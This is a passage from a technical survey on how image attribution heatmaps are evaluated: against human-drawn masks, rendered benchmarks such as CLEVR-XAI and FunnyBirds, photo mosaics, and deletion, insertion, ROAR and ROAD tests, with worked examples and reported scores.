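On the gender photographs, Guided Backpropagation had the second-highest IoU, 0.35, compared with 0.13 for Grad-CAM. But Guided Backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, which Grad-CAM passed. A heatmap can therefore match what people marked well even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned.

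### Labelling neurons instead of drawing masks

Drawing masks by hand for a collection as large as ImageNet would take a lot of work. Singla and Feizi (2021) made the masks for *Salient ImageNet* semi-automatically. People label the patterns that a network responds to, and the network's activation maps show where those patterns are in each image.

They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. The last layer before the class scores has 2,048 neurons. For each class i and neuron j, they calculated an importance value:

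$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here r̄_j(i) is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to class i, and w_{i,j} is the weight connecting the neuron to the class score. A neuron is important if it is usually active for the class and raises the class score when active. Singla and Feizi chose 232 classes and kept the five most important neurons for each, which gave 1,160 neurons to label.

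Five workers on Mechanical Turk judged each neuron. They saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images that software had altered to activate it more strongly. The altered images help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

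The workers decided whether the pattern was part of the main object, part of a separate object or part of the background. Singla and Feizi used the majority answer to label each neuron "core" if the pattern was part of the main object and "spurious" otherwise. This gave 1,000 core neurons and 160 spurious ones. In 93 classes, at least one of the five neurons was spurious. In three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five were.

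They then extended each neuron's label from the five images the workers had looked at to the 65 images in the class's training set that activated the neuron most. The neuron's activation map for each image became a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1. The finished dataset contains 52,521 images.

Singla and Feizi checked the extension by showing workers the five images with the highest activation and the five with the lowest, out of each set of 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious neurons, or 95%, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same pattern in both groups. This is good evidence that the labels extend to more images, but it doesn't measure how accurate the borders of the masks are. The check also left out the 1,000 core neurons. Singla and Feizi note that a mask may cover only part of a pattern, and the method may miss features without a clear location, such as gender or race.

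They built the dataset to test classifiers, by adding noise to the core or spurious regions and measuring how far accuracy falls. The masks can also be used to test attribution methods. Unlike object outlines, they include patterns outside the object, such as the water around a duck, so a heatmap that highlights the water need not count as wrong. However, the masks come from one network, and another network may ignore the water. They are also computed in much the same way as class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, so methods that produce similar coarse heatmaps may match them for that reason alone.

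### The objection that models and people decide differently

Ju and colleagues argue that human annotations should not serve as the ground truth for attribution methods at all. Their argument, which they call the first "logic trap", runs as follows:

1. An attribution should reflect how the model arrived at its output, whether or not people find it convincing.
2. Human annotations reflect how people arrive at the answer.
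3. Models often rely on correlations that people would find unreasonable, even when their predictions are correct.
4. A faithful attribution may therefore look absurd to people, and a mismatch with the annotation doesn't show that the attribution is wrong.

Ju and colleagues conclude from three premises that researchers can't use human annotations to evaluate attributions quantitatively. The first premise is Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, and the second describes what annotators do when they mark evidence. The third depends on how models behave, so Ju and colleagues tested it.

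Researchers trained BERT-base, a language model, on RACE, a collection of reading tests. Each item has a document, a question and several possible answers. The model answered 65.7% of the items correctly. The researchers then removed the questions and ran the same model again. It kept its original answer on 64.0% of all items and on 68.4% of those it had answered correctly. In most of these cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would consider the question essential and mark it.

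The experiment supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the questions. The model changed more than a third of its answers without them. Where an answer stayed the same, the model may have used the question when it was there and relied on other clues when it was missing.

The fourth step follows from the first three, but the conclusion goes further. If a model relied on the marked words in almost every text, average scores over many texts could still provide some evidence about faithfulness. But researchers would first have to show that the model relies on those words, which they can't do with the annotations.

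Comparing two methods on the same model doesn't solve the problem either. In the pancreas data in *Saliency-Bench*, the healthy and tumour scans come from different sources. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that a classifier might learn to recognise the source instead of the tumour. If it did, the method that scored higher against the tumour mask could be the less faithful one.

Ju and colleagues concede that annotations have some value. Many attribution methods work without human annotations, so if their scores resemble the annotations, the resemblance may come from the model. For photographs, this overstates their value, because an edge detector or a guess at the centre of the picture can also match an outline without using the model. Only a closer match than these baselines achieve is evidence that a heatmap reflects the model.

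### Plausibility as a goal in its own right

Some researchers who collect human masks don't claim to measure faithfulness with them. Mohseni and colleagues write that their benchmark is not intended to measure it and assume that the heatmaps under test are already faithful. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report plausibility, the match with human masks, separately from faithfulness. They consider it worth measuring because people have to understand and use the explanations.

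Some evidence supports this view. Mohseni and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations that didn't fit people's expectations could reduce their trust in a model and their reliance on it. They also cite a study with experts in law and criminal justice in which misleading explanations significantly increased trust. A plausible heatmap from an unfaithful method may therefore do more harm than an odd one, because people have no reason to doubt it.

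Masks are better justified as a way of detecting bad models. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* explains that heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. Suppose a hospital wants to test a tumour classifier and has an attribution method that other tests have shown to be faithful for that classifier. With annotated masks, the hospital can check thousands of scans without anyone looking at every heatmap. If most of the attribution falls outside the tumours, the hospital has a reason to distrust the classifier, even if its diagnoses are accurate.

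The argument by Ju and colleagues doesn't rule out this use, because the hospital is using the mask to judge the classifier rather than the attribution method. But the hospital still needs separate evidence that the method is faithful. Without it, a low score could mean that the classifier doesn't use the tumour, or that it does and the heatmap fails to show this.

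## Rendered scenes and image mosaics with known relevant regions

A hospital that has tumour masks still can't tell whether its classifier uses the tumour. Constructed benchmarks are meant to remove this doubt. For example, researchers can generate images in which one region contains the information needed for the task, then train a network until it answers correctly.

Graphics software can produce as many images as an experiment needs and records which object each pixel belongs to, so the masks are exact. Researchers also control the background, so they can leave out cues such as the grass that a classifier of photographs may partly rely on to recognise a cow. They test the network on unaltered images from the same generator as the training images, so it never has to process the unfamiliar pictures that deletion tests create. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring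 SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, count sixteen constructed benchmarks for images, including some that paste objects into photographs or plant watermarks in them.

### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras and colleagues built their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, on CLEVR, an existing dataset in which a network answers questions about rendered scenes. Each of the 10,000 test images shows 3 to 10 cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface, in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. One question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The mask for it takes three steps:

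1. The generator stores a scene graph, a list of all the objects with their positions and properties.
2. Each question also exists as a short program. For the cyan sphere, the program starts with all the objects, keeps the tiny ones, then the cyan ones, then the spheres, checks that exactly one is left and looks up its material. Running it on the scene graph gives both the correct answer and the object that the question is about.
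3. The software renders the scene again with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour. The pixels with the target's colour become the mask.

Arras and colleagues chose question answering over ordinary classification because a classifier processes a photograph in much the same way whichever class is being explained, so heatmaps for different classes tend to look alike. In CLEVR-XAI, one picture can have several questions with different masks. The target covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels on average, and all the objects together cover 2,654. An edge detector would therefore do badly, because it outlines every object.

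The 39,761 simple questions each ask for one property of one object. The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations, and their programs have up to 24 steps. A complex question has no single correct mask. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, picks out the only sphere among them and then finds everything else of the same size. The sphere clearly matters, but the network may also need the objects it has to compare with the sphere. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each question, from the narrowest to the widest.

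### Scores on the simple questions

They trained a Relation Network, which extracts features from the image with four convolutional layers and then compares pairs of positions in light of the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and only those count towards the scores, because a heatmap can correctly explain a wrong answer and still fall outside the mask. For example, when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". The LRP heatmap highlighted a small brown cylinder instead of the ball, so its mass accuracy was 0, even though it probably shows correctly where the network went wrong.

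The table gives mean scores for seven of the eleven methods listed in the results. Zhang and colleagues introduced Excitation Backprop along with the pointing game. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, target, colour questions only | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
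| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

A uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03 on the target, so even the plain gradient is far above chance.

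Grad-CAM scores low largely because of this particular network's architecture. The last convolutional layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each about 18 pixels wide. One cell covers roughly 330 pixels, while a small object covers 189 on average, so even a single cell in the right place would put over 40% of its attribution outside the mask. A Relation Network also receives the question only after the convolutional layers, and when Grad-CAM averages the gradient, it discards much of the information about which object the question selected. Arras and colleagues also give the averaging as a reason for the low score. On objects of at least 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55.

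### Whether the network looks only at the target

The scores assume that the network bases its answer on the target object. This assumption is safest for questions about colour, because a sphere's colour appears only on the sphere. Its shape might also be visible in its shadow or in the outline of the empty floor around it. The masks leave out shadows, so a faithful heatmap would score poorly if the network used shadows to identify shapes. Arras and colleagues point out that objects often overlap, which makes the empty space around them an unreliable clue to their shape.

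To check the assumption, they repeated the comparison with colour questions alone. The scores of the three best methods changed by no more than 0.02. They conclude that the network mainly uses the target, whatever the question. This is partly circular, because it relies on heatmaps to show which parts of the image the network uses. Still, if the network often used shadows to identify shapes, these three methods should have scored noticeably higher when only colour questions were included.

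Colour questions don't show whether the network also uses objects other than the target. To report the colour of the small metal cube, a network has to find the cube, and it may compare the cube with its neighbours to tell whether it is small. The last column of the table suggests that this matters. Integrated Gradients places 0.97 of its attribution on objects but only 0.71 on the target, which leaves about 0.26 on other objects. Either the network compared the target with those objects or the method credited them wrongly.

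The complex questions raise the same problem. These are mean mass accuracies for correct answers, leaving out counting questions and questions about whether something exists when the answer is no:

| Mask, with its contents in the shiny-sphere example | Average share of the image | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sphere | 5% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The sphere and the other objects of its size | 6% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
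| Those objects and all the shiny ones | 12% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Every object | 16% | 0.96 | 0.97 |

LRP leads by 0.15 with the narrowest mask and trails by 0.01 with the widest. Its advantage thus depends on how much the network needs objects other than the one the question is about, and the construction of the scenes doesn't determine that.

### Tuning on the test itself

Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method, with different ways of merging the colour channels for each, and reported the best result. They chose the variants using the same simple questions they scored them on. There were so many questions that luck can't explain much of the result. But someone who wants to explain a chest X-ray classifier has no such masks for choosing a variant, so they shouldn't expect a method to do as well as it does in the table.

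Integrated Gradients' results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Mass accuracy on the target is 0.71 with the best baseline, a grey close to that of the floor, but only 0.27 with a black one. Pixels that match the baseline always get zero attribution, so the grey baseline removes almost all of the floor from the heatmap, whatever the network does. This helps explain the method's score of 0.97 on all objects, so that score is weak evidence that the method is faithful.

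LRP also needs a good choice among its several rules for sharing out a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron with a score of 2 receives contributions of +3, +1 and −2. One rule shares the score in proportion to all three contributions, giving 3, 1 and −2. Another ignores negative contributions and gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Arras and colleagues had their best results with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and a special rule for the input. Using the proportional rule in every layer did very badly.

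One of the three researchers, Wojciech Samek, was also among the inventors of LRP, so he had an interest in its success. The team tried many configurations of LRP but only two of the plain gradient. Excitation Backprop, which another group developed, came second. It is mathematically the same as LRP with the positive-only rule in every layer, so the good result doesn't depend only on the winning configuration, which is somewhat reassuring. But the same team chose the network, the task and the scores.

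LRP has some independent support. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested it on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They found that it could outperform every other method tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and that the result depended on the network's architecture.

### Removing parts from rendered birds

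A network that answers correctly must use information from the target, but it may use only part of that information. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measure what the network uses instead of assuming it. They render 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, in front of random background objects and in varying light. They measure how much the beak matters for one image by rendering the same bird without a beak and recording how far the score for its species falls.

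Hesse and colleagues trained the network on incomplete birds, removing between zero and five parts at random from the birds in half of the 50,000 training images. If several species share the remaining parts, all of them count as correct labels. The network has therefore already seen birds with missing parts when the beak is removed from one of the 500 test images. Covering the beak with a black square would create the usual problem of showing the network a kind of picture it has never seen.

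They add up a heatmap's attribution within each part and compare the order of the parts with the order of the measured drops. The comparison uses the rank correlation ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and the score is its average over all images, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Suppose removing the beak matters most, followed by the wings, tail, feet and eyes, but a heatmap swaps the beak and the tail. Then ρ is 0.6 and the image contributes 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5 for random orders.

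Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the background affected the networks' output. They removed the background objects one at a time. For the three networks in the table below, at least 99% of these removals changed the score by less than 5%. When they removed all five parts of the bird, classification was no better than guessing.

VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between them through attention. Two of the methods are specific to transformers: attention rollout, which follows the attention weights back through the layers, and a version of LRP by Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

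| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 |
| LRP for transformers | – | – | 0.74 |

The best score is about what a method would get if it swapped the beak and the tail in every image, and on ResNet-50 no method in the table is far above chance. The differences between the top scores are small. When Hesse and colleagues trained the same networks a second time, scores for the two methods they rechecked changed by up to 0.03, as much as the gap between RISE and attention rollout on the transformer.

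The measured drops aren't a perfect reference either. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings allow 2,592 combinations, and only 50 of them are species, so two or three parts will often be enough to identify a bird. If the network uses both the tail and the wings but either is sufficient, removing one may barely change the network's output, and both will seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that scoring methods against these drops treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately. This scoring may also favour methods such as RISE that themselves hide parts of the image.

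Another test checks whether the heatmap changes with the species being explained. Hesse and colleagues choose two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird in the image. For instance, one might share its beak and feet, and the other its tail and wings. The heatmap for each species should put more attribution on the parts that species shares with the bird than the other species' heatmap does. On the vision transformer, LRP passed in 95% of cases and Grad-CAM in 48%, which is no better than chance. Grad-CAM passed in 93% of cases on VGG16, so good results on one kind of network don't reliably predict good results on another.

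Hesse and colleagues also average several of their scores into one number per method. LIME scores poorly on this average, at about 0.3 on all three networks. It gets zero on the two tests just described because their version of LIME marks pixels only as important or unimportant, so it gives no ranking of parts to compare. On completeness, which needs only a set of important parts, LIME scores between 0.86 and 0.91.

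LRP also did well on transformers in a 2026 comparison that used annotated masks on real photographs. *Playing the network backward* reports that two versions of LRP lead the pointing game on ViT-B/16 once every heatmap has the same resolution. Before that adjustment, the comparison was unfair to fine heatmaps because Quantus, a widely used software package, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest score lies in the mask. LIME gives whole patches the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for first place. Picking one of them at random removes most of LIME's advantage. Unlike FunnyBirds, the comparison doesn't test whether the transformer used the marked objects.

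### Mosaics of real photographs

Rendered birds and cubes look unlike the photographs that most classifiers process. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) instead join four existing photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class such as "cat" and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution in the heatmap for "cat" that falls on the cat photographs. A heatmap that ignores the class should average 0.5, because the cat photographs make up half the mosaic.

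This requires only class labels, which every classification dataset already has, and works on a trained classifier as it is. Apart from the seams between the tiles, every pixel comes from an ordinary photograph, and each tile keeps its original resolution. The score tends to be higher when the two target photographs are next to each other, so Arias-Duart and colleagues place the tiles at random.

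They compared six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets, and found LRP and Grad-CAM consistently reliable. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced much the same heatmap regardless of the class being explained. Grad-CAM, which came last in CLEVR-XAI, probably benefits here from the size of the target, since a tile is 224 pixels wide, many times the width of a Grad-CAM cell. They ran Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, the setting that greatly lowered its scores in CLEVR-XAI.

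The Focus score also ignores negative attributions. If a heatmap for "cat" gives the dog photographs negative scores, it correctly marks them as evidence against "cat", but the Focus score gives no credit for this. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends the mosaic evaluation to count such pixels as correct. This extended comparison excludes methods that produce only positive scores.

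*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses a similar test, the grid pointing game, which Böhle had introduced the year before. Each class appears at most once in the grid, and the score is the share of positive attribution in the right tile. Despite its name, the test measures a form of mass accuracy, with the tile as the mask. A uniform heatmap scores 0.25 on a two-by-two grid. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence.

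When gradient-based methods assigned scores to pixels, positive attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. Grad-CAM explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task. Rao and colleagues therefore applied the other methods at that layer too, treating everything before it as preprocessing. Integrated Gradients then located the right tile about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's lead in such comparisons may come from the layer at which researchers apply it.

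Blurring had a similar effect. Once Rao and colleagues had heavily blurred its heatmaps, pixel-level Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM on VGG11. The individual pixel scores were noisy, but their local averages pointed to the right tile.

### Disconnecting the tiles

Mosaic tests assume that evidence for a class appears only in photographs of that class. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The network had classified each photograph correctly when it was shown alone. In the grid, covering parts of the second dog changed the network's score for the first dog's breed, presumably because the two dogs share features such as fur. A heatmap for the first breed that correctly highlights the second dog as well therefore gets a lower benchmark score.

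Arias-Duart and colleagues recognise that a low score may be due to the classifier rather than the attribution method. If a heatmap for "cat" highlights part of a dog photograph, they examine that part as a possible bias in the classifier. This works only if the attribution method is reliable, so the same low score can't be evidence against both the method and the classifier.

Rao and colleagues solved the problem by changing the network so that each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classification step. They call this setting DiFull. The score for the first dog then depends only on its own tile, so any attribution to another tile must be wrong. Blacking out the other tiles would not guarantee this, because the network can still respond to the shape and position of a black square.

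They also filled the bottom-right tile with a photograph of the same class as the top-left one. A method that highlights anything resembling the class will mark both tiles, although only one can affect the score. Grad-CAM marked both. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 in each tile, and the gradient is 1 in the connected tile and 0 in the other. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it, so each tile gets 2. LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own gradient, which gives 4 and 0.

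The gradient-based methods had nearly perfect scores on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected tile is zero by definition. Guided Backpropagation scored as well as the others, although its heatmaps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. A high score on DiFull is therefore only weak evidence for a method, though a low score is strong evidence against it.

The changed network also differs from the networks people normally use. In a milder version, Rao and colleagues restricted only the final step to one tile, so features near a border could still draw on the neighbouring tile, and the results were very similar. Neither version tests where the attribution falls inside the correct tile. If the tile shows a cow in a meadow, a heatmap that marks only the grass gets the same score as one that marks only the cow.

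## Numeric tests that need no mask

To test more directly whether a network relies on the grass around a cow, one can remove the grass, run the network again and measure how far the "cow" score falls. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko argued in *RISE* (2018) for testing heatmaps this way, without human masks. Their example was a network that recognises a car by the road. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the road would score badly against the car's outline, but removing the road would lower the "car" score and confirm that the heatmap was right.

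Mask-free tests need only a trained model, an input and a heatmap. A hospital can run them on its own classifier and scans, even if no radiologist has marked the scans, whereas CLEVR-XAI scores come from a network trained on rendered images of simple shapes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues defined two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
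2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value such as grey, run the network and record the probability of the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the probability fell quickly, which counts as a good result.

Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels, beginning with the highest-ranked. Here a large area is better.

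Suppose an image of a goldfish has four equal regions, A to D, and the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9. One heatmap ranks the regions A, B, C, D and another ranks them D, C, B, A.

| Regions removed | Probability, order A, B, C, D | Probability, order D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the four results gives areas of 0.30 and 0.70, so the first heatmap scores better. The table also contains the first heatmap's insertion curve. Removing D, C and B leaves an image with only region A, so the probability for that image is 0.6. Reading the last column upwards gives the whole insertion curve, which has an area of 0.70. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that inserting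 the most important pixels first is equivalent to deleting the least important first, provided that the replacement values are the same.

Both curves follow the score of a single class, and that score may hardly change while another class overtakes it. Gevaert and colleagues therefore added a test that counts how many pixels they have to remove before the predicted class changes.

Deletion also favours sharp heatmaps, while insertion favours spread-out ones, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The paper recommends deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion begins with an image far from it. The paper's own attribution method does best in deletion.

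### Unfamiliar images and the choice of replacement

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

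No replacement value is neutral for every image. Replacing a pixel with the average colour changes nothing if the pixel already has that colour. Random colours destroy more information but add sharp specks. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background can look like a balloon, so for insertion they started from a blurred image. For deletion they kept a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

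These choices can change which method scores best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When they deleted the most important pixels first, gradient × input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they used random colours.

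When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first, where a slow fall is better, the order of the methods was roughly reversed. The edge detector, which ignores the network, was now among the best, and gradient × input came last. They explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, which can be replaced with little loss of information. Painting over an edge with the average colour, however, changes its contrast but leaves it visible.

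### When either of two features is enough

Deletion can also fail when the altered images cause no problems. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an OR model, which outputs 1 if at least one of two inputs is active. If both are active, deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so the first input removed wrongly counts as useless. A photograph with two cats could produce the same result, since one cat is enough for the label "cat".

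Insertion handles this case better, because adding either input to a blank image raises the output from 0 to 1. But it fails in the opposite case, where the model needs both inputs, because the first one added has no effect.

Sensitivity-n avoids removing features in a fixed order. Ancona and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Gevaert and colleagues quote their definition: an attribution method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the attributions add up to the change in output when those features are removed. No method satisfies this for every n, so the test measures a correlation instead. A researcher removes many random sets S of n features and computes

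$$r\Big(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; F(x) - F(x_S)\Big)$$

where a_i is the attribution of feature i, x_S is the input without the features in S, and r is the Pearson correlation over all the sets.

Take the OR model again, with both inputs active and a third input that the model ignores. One heatmap gives the three inputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0 and 0. With n = 2 there are three possible sets:

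| Inputs removed | Fall in output | Sum for (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Sum for (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The correlation is 1 for the heatmap that splits the credit and 0.5 for the other. With n = 1, the output never changes, so the correlation is undefined. The result depends on n, and a researcher who removes features only one at a time will not detect the OR.

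On a large photograph, the usual 100 random sets of pixels are a tiny sample of the possible sets, so the score is noisy. Gevaert and colleagues reduced the noise by removing whole segments of the image instead of separate pixels. The test still needs a replacement value, so it shares deletion's problem of giving the model unfamiliar images.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve that problem with remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They compute a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. The new network is therefore tested on the same kind of altered image it was trained on. If its accuracy is low, the replaced pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones lacked.

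They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were related to the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the four useful ones last, and removed them from the top of the ranking down. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless features.

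They then tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five ResNet-50 networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't improve them. Only two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

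The basic methods' poor results depend partly on how ROAR treats signs. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, so that strongly negative scores also counted as important, the three methods did slightly better than random.

### What a retrained network can learn instead

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network may not work like the old one. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that relies only on feature x₁, although x₂ would serve equally well. A correct heatmap highlights x₁. A model retrained without x₁ uses x₂ instead and reaches the same accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct heatmap as wrong.

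Hooker and colleagues knew of this limit. They removed pixels in stages and expected accuracy to drop sharply once the last redundant feature was gone. Such a drop can show that features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for a related reason. They argue that ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, whereas a heatmap is supposed to show which features a particular model uses. A doctor who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a timestamp can't find out by checking whether another classifier works well without it.

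The holes that ROAR cuts in an image can reveal the correct answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on the side where the object was. The retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

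They found the same leak in real data. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks only on the pattern of removed and remaining pixels, without their colours. For one variant of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

### Making the holes harder to detect

Rong and colleagues call their fix ROAD, for remove and debias. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours instead of one fixed colour. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 60 and the diagonal ones 30, the new pixel gets 40 + 10 = 50. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

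To test the repair, they ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. They then measured the rank correlation between the two rankings and checked whether retraining changed the ranking.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
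| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference, ROAD omits it, which cut the time to test one attribution method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The objection about redundant features also no longer applies, because the network under test is the original one. But the OR problem remains. All eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, so the table doesn't show how well the rankings would agree for methods as different as LIME and Grad-CAM.

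Generative software can fill larger holes more convincingly. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, used it inside LIME, which also has to replace the parts of an image it removes. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network extracts from two sets of images, to measure how far the altered images differed from real photographs. The distance was 30.5 when they filled each segment with its average colour and 6.7 when they used LaMa, a recent inpainting model. An older model, DeepFill, did worse than average colour, with a distance of 56.5.

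A good inpainting model can also restore what was removed. In one photograph, removing a segment left thin edges of three rose hips visible, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in from those edges. In a deletion test, the score would stay high and the rose hips would seem unimportant. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the hole by a few pixels, but a wider hole also removes pixels that the heatmap may not have marked.

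Another option is to train the network on images with parts missing. Hesse and colleagues did this by including incomplete birds in their rendered training data. Researchers can also fine-tune an existing network on altered images, as in F-Fidelity, a test that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025. Fine-tuning takes less compute than retraining from scratch, as ROAR does, but it still changes the network that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

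### An advantage for blurry heatmaps

The shape of the removed region affects the results even with retraining or ROAD. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) tested removing pixels at random from bird photographs, either scattered or in a single rectangle. With half of each image removed, retrained networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a rectangle. A network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not if they are missing too. ROAR would therefore rate the rectangle as far better, although neither method used any information about a model.

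This casts doubt on ROAR's main result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. These two methods may have scored best because they found the important pixels or because they left larger holes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought its ROAR result level with those of Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation.

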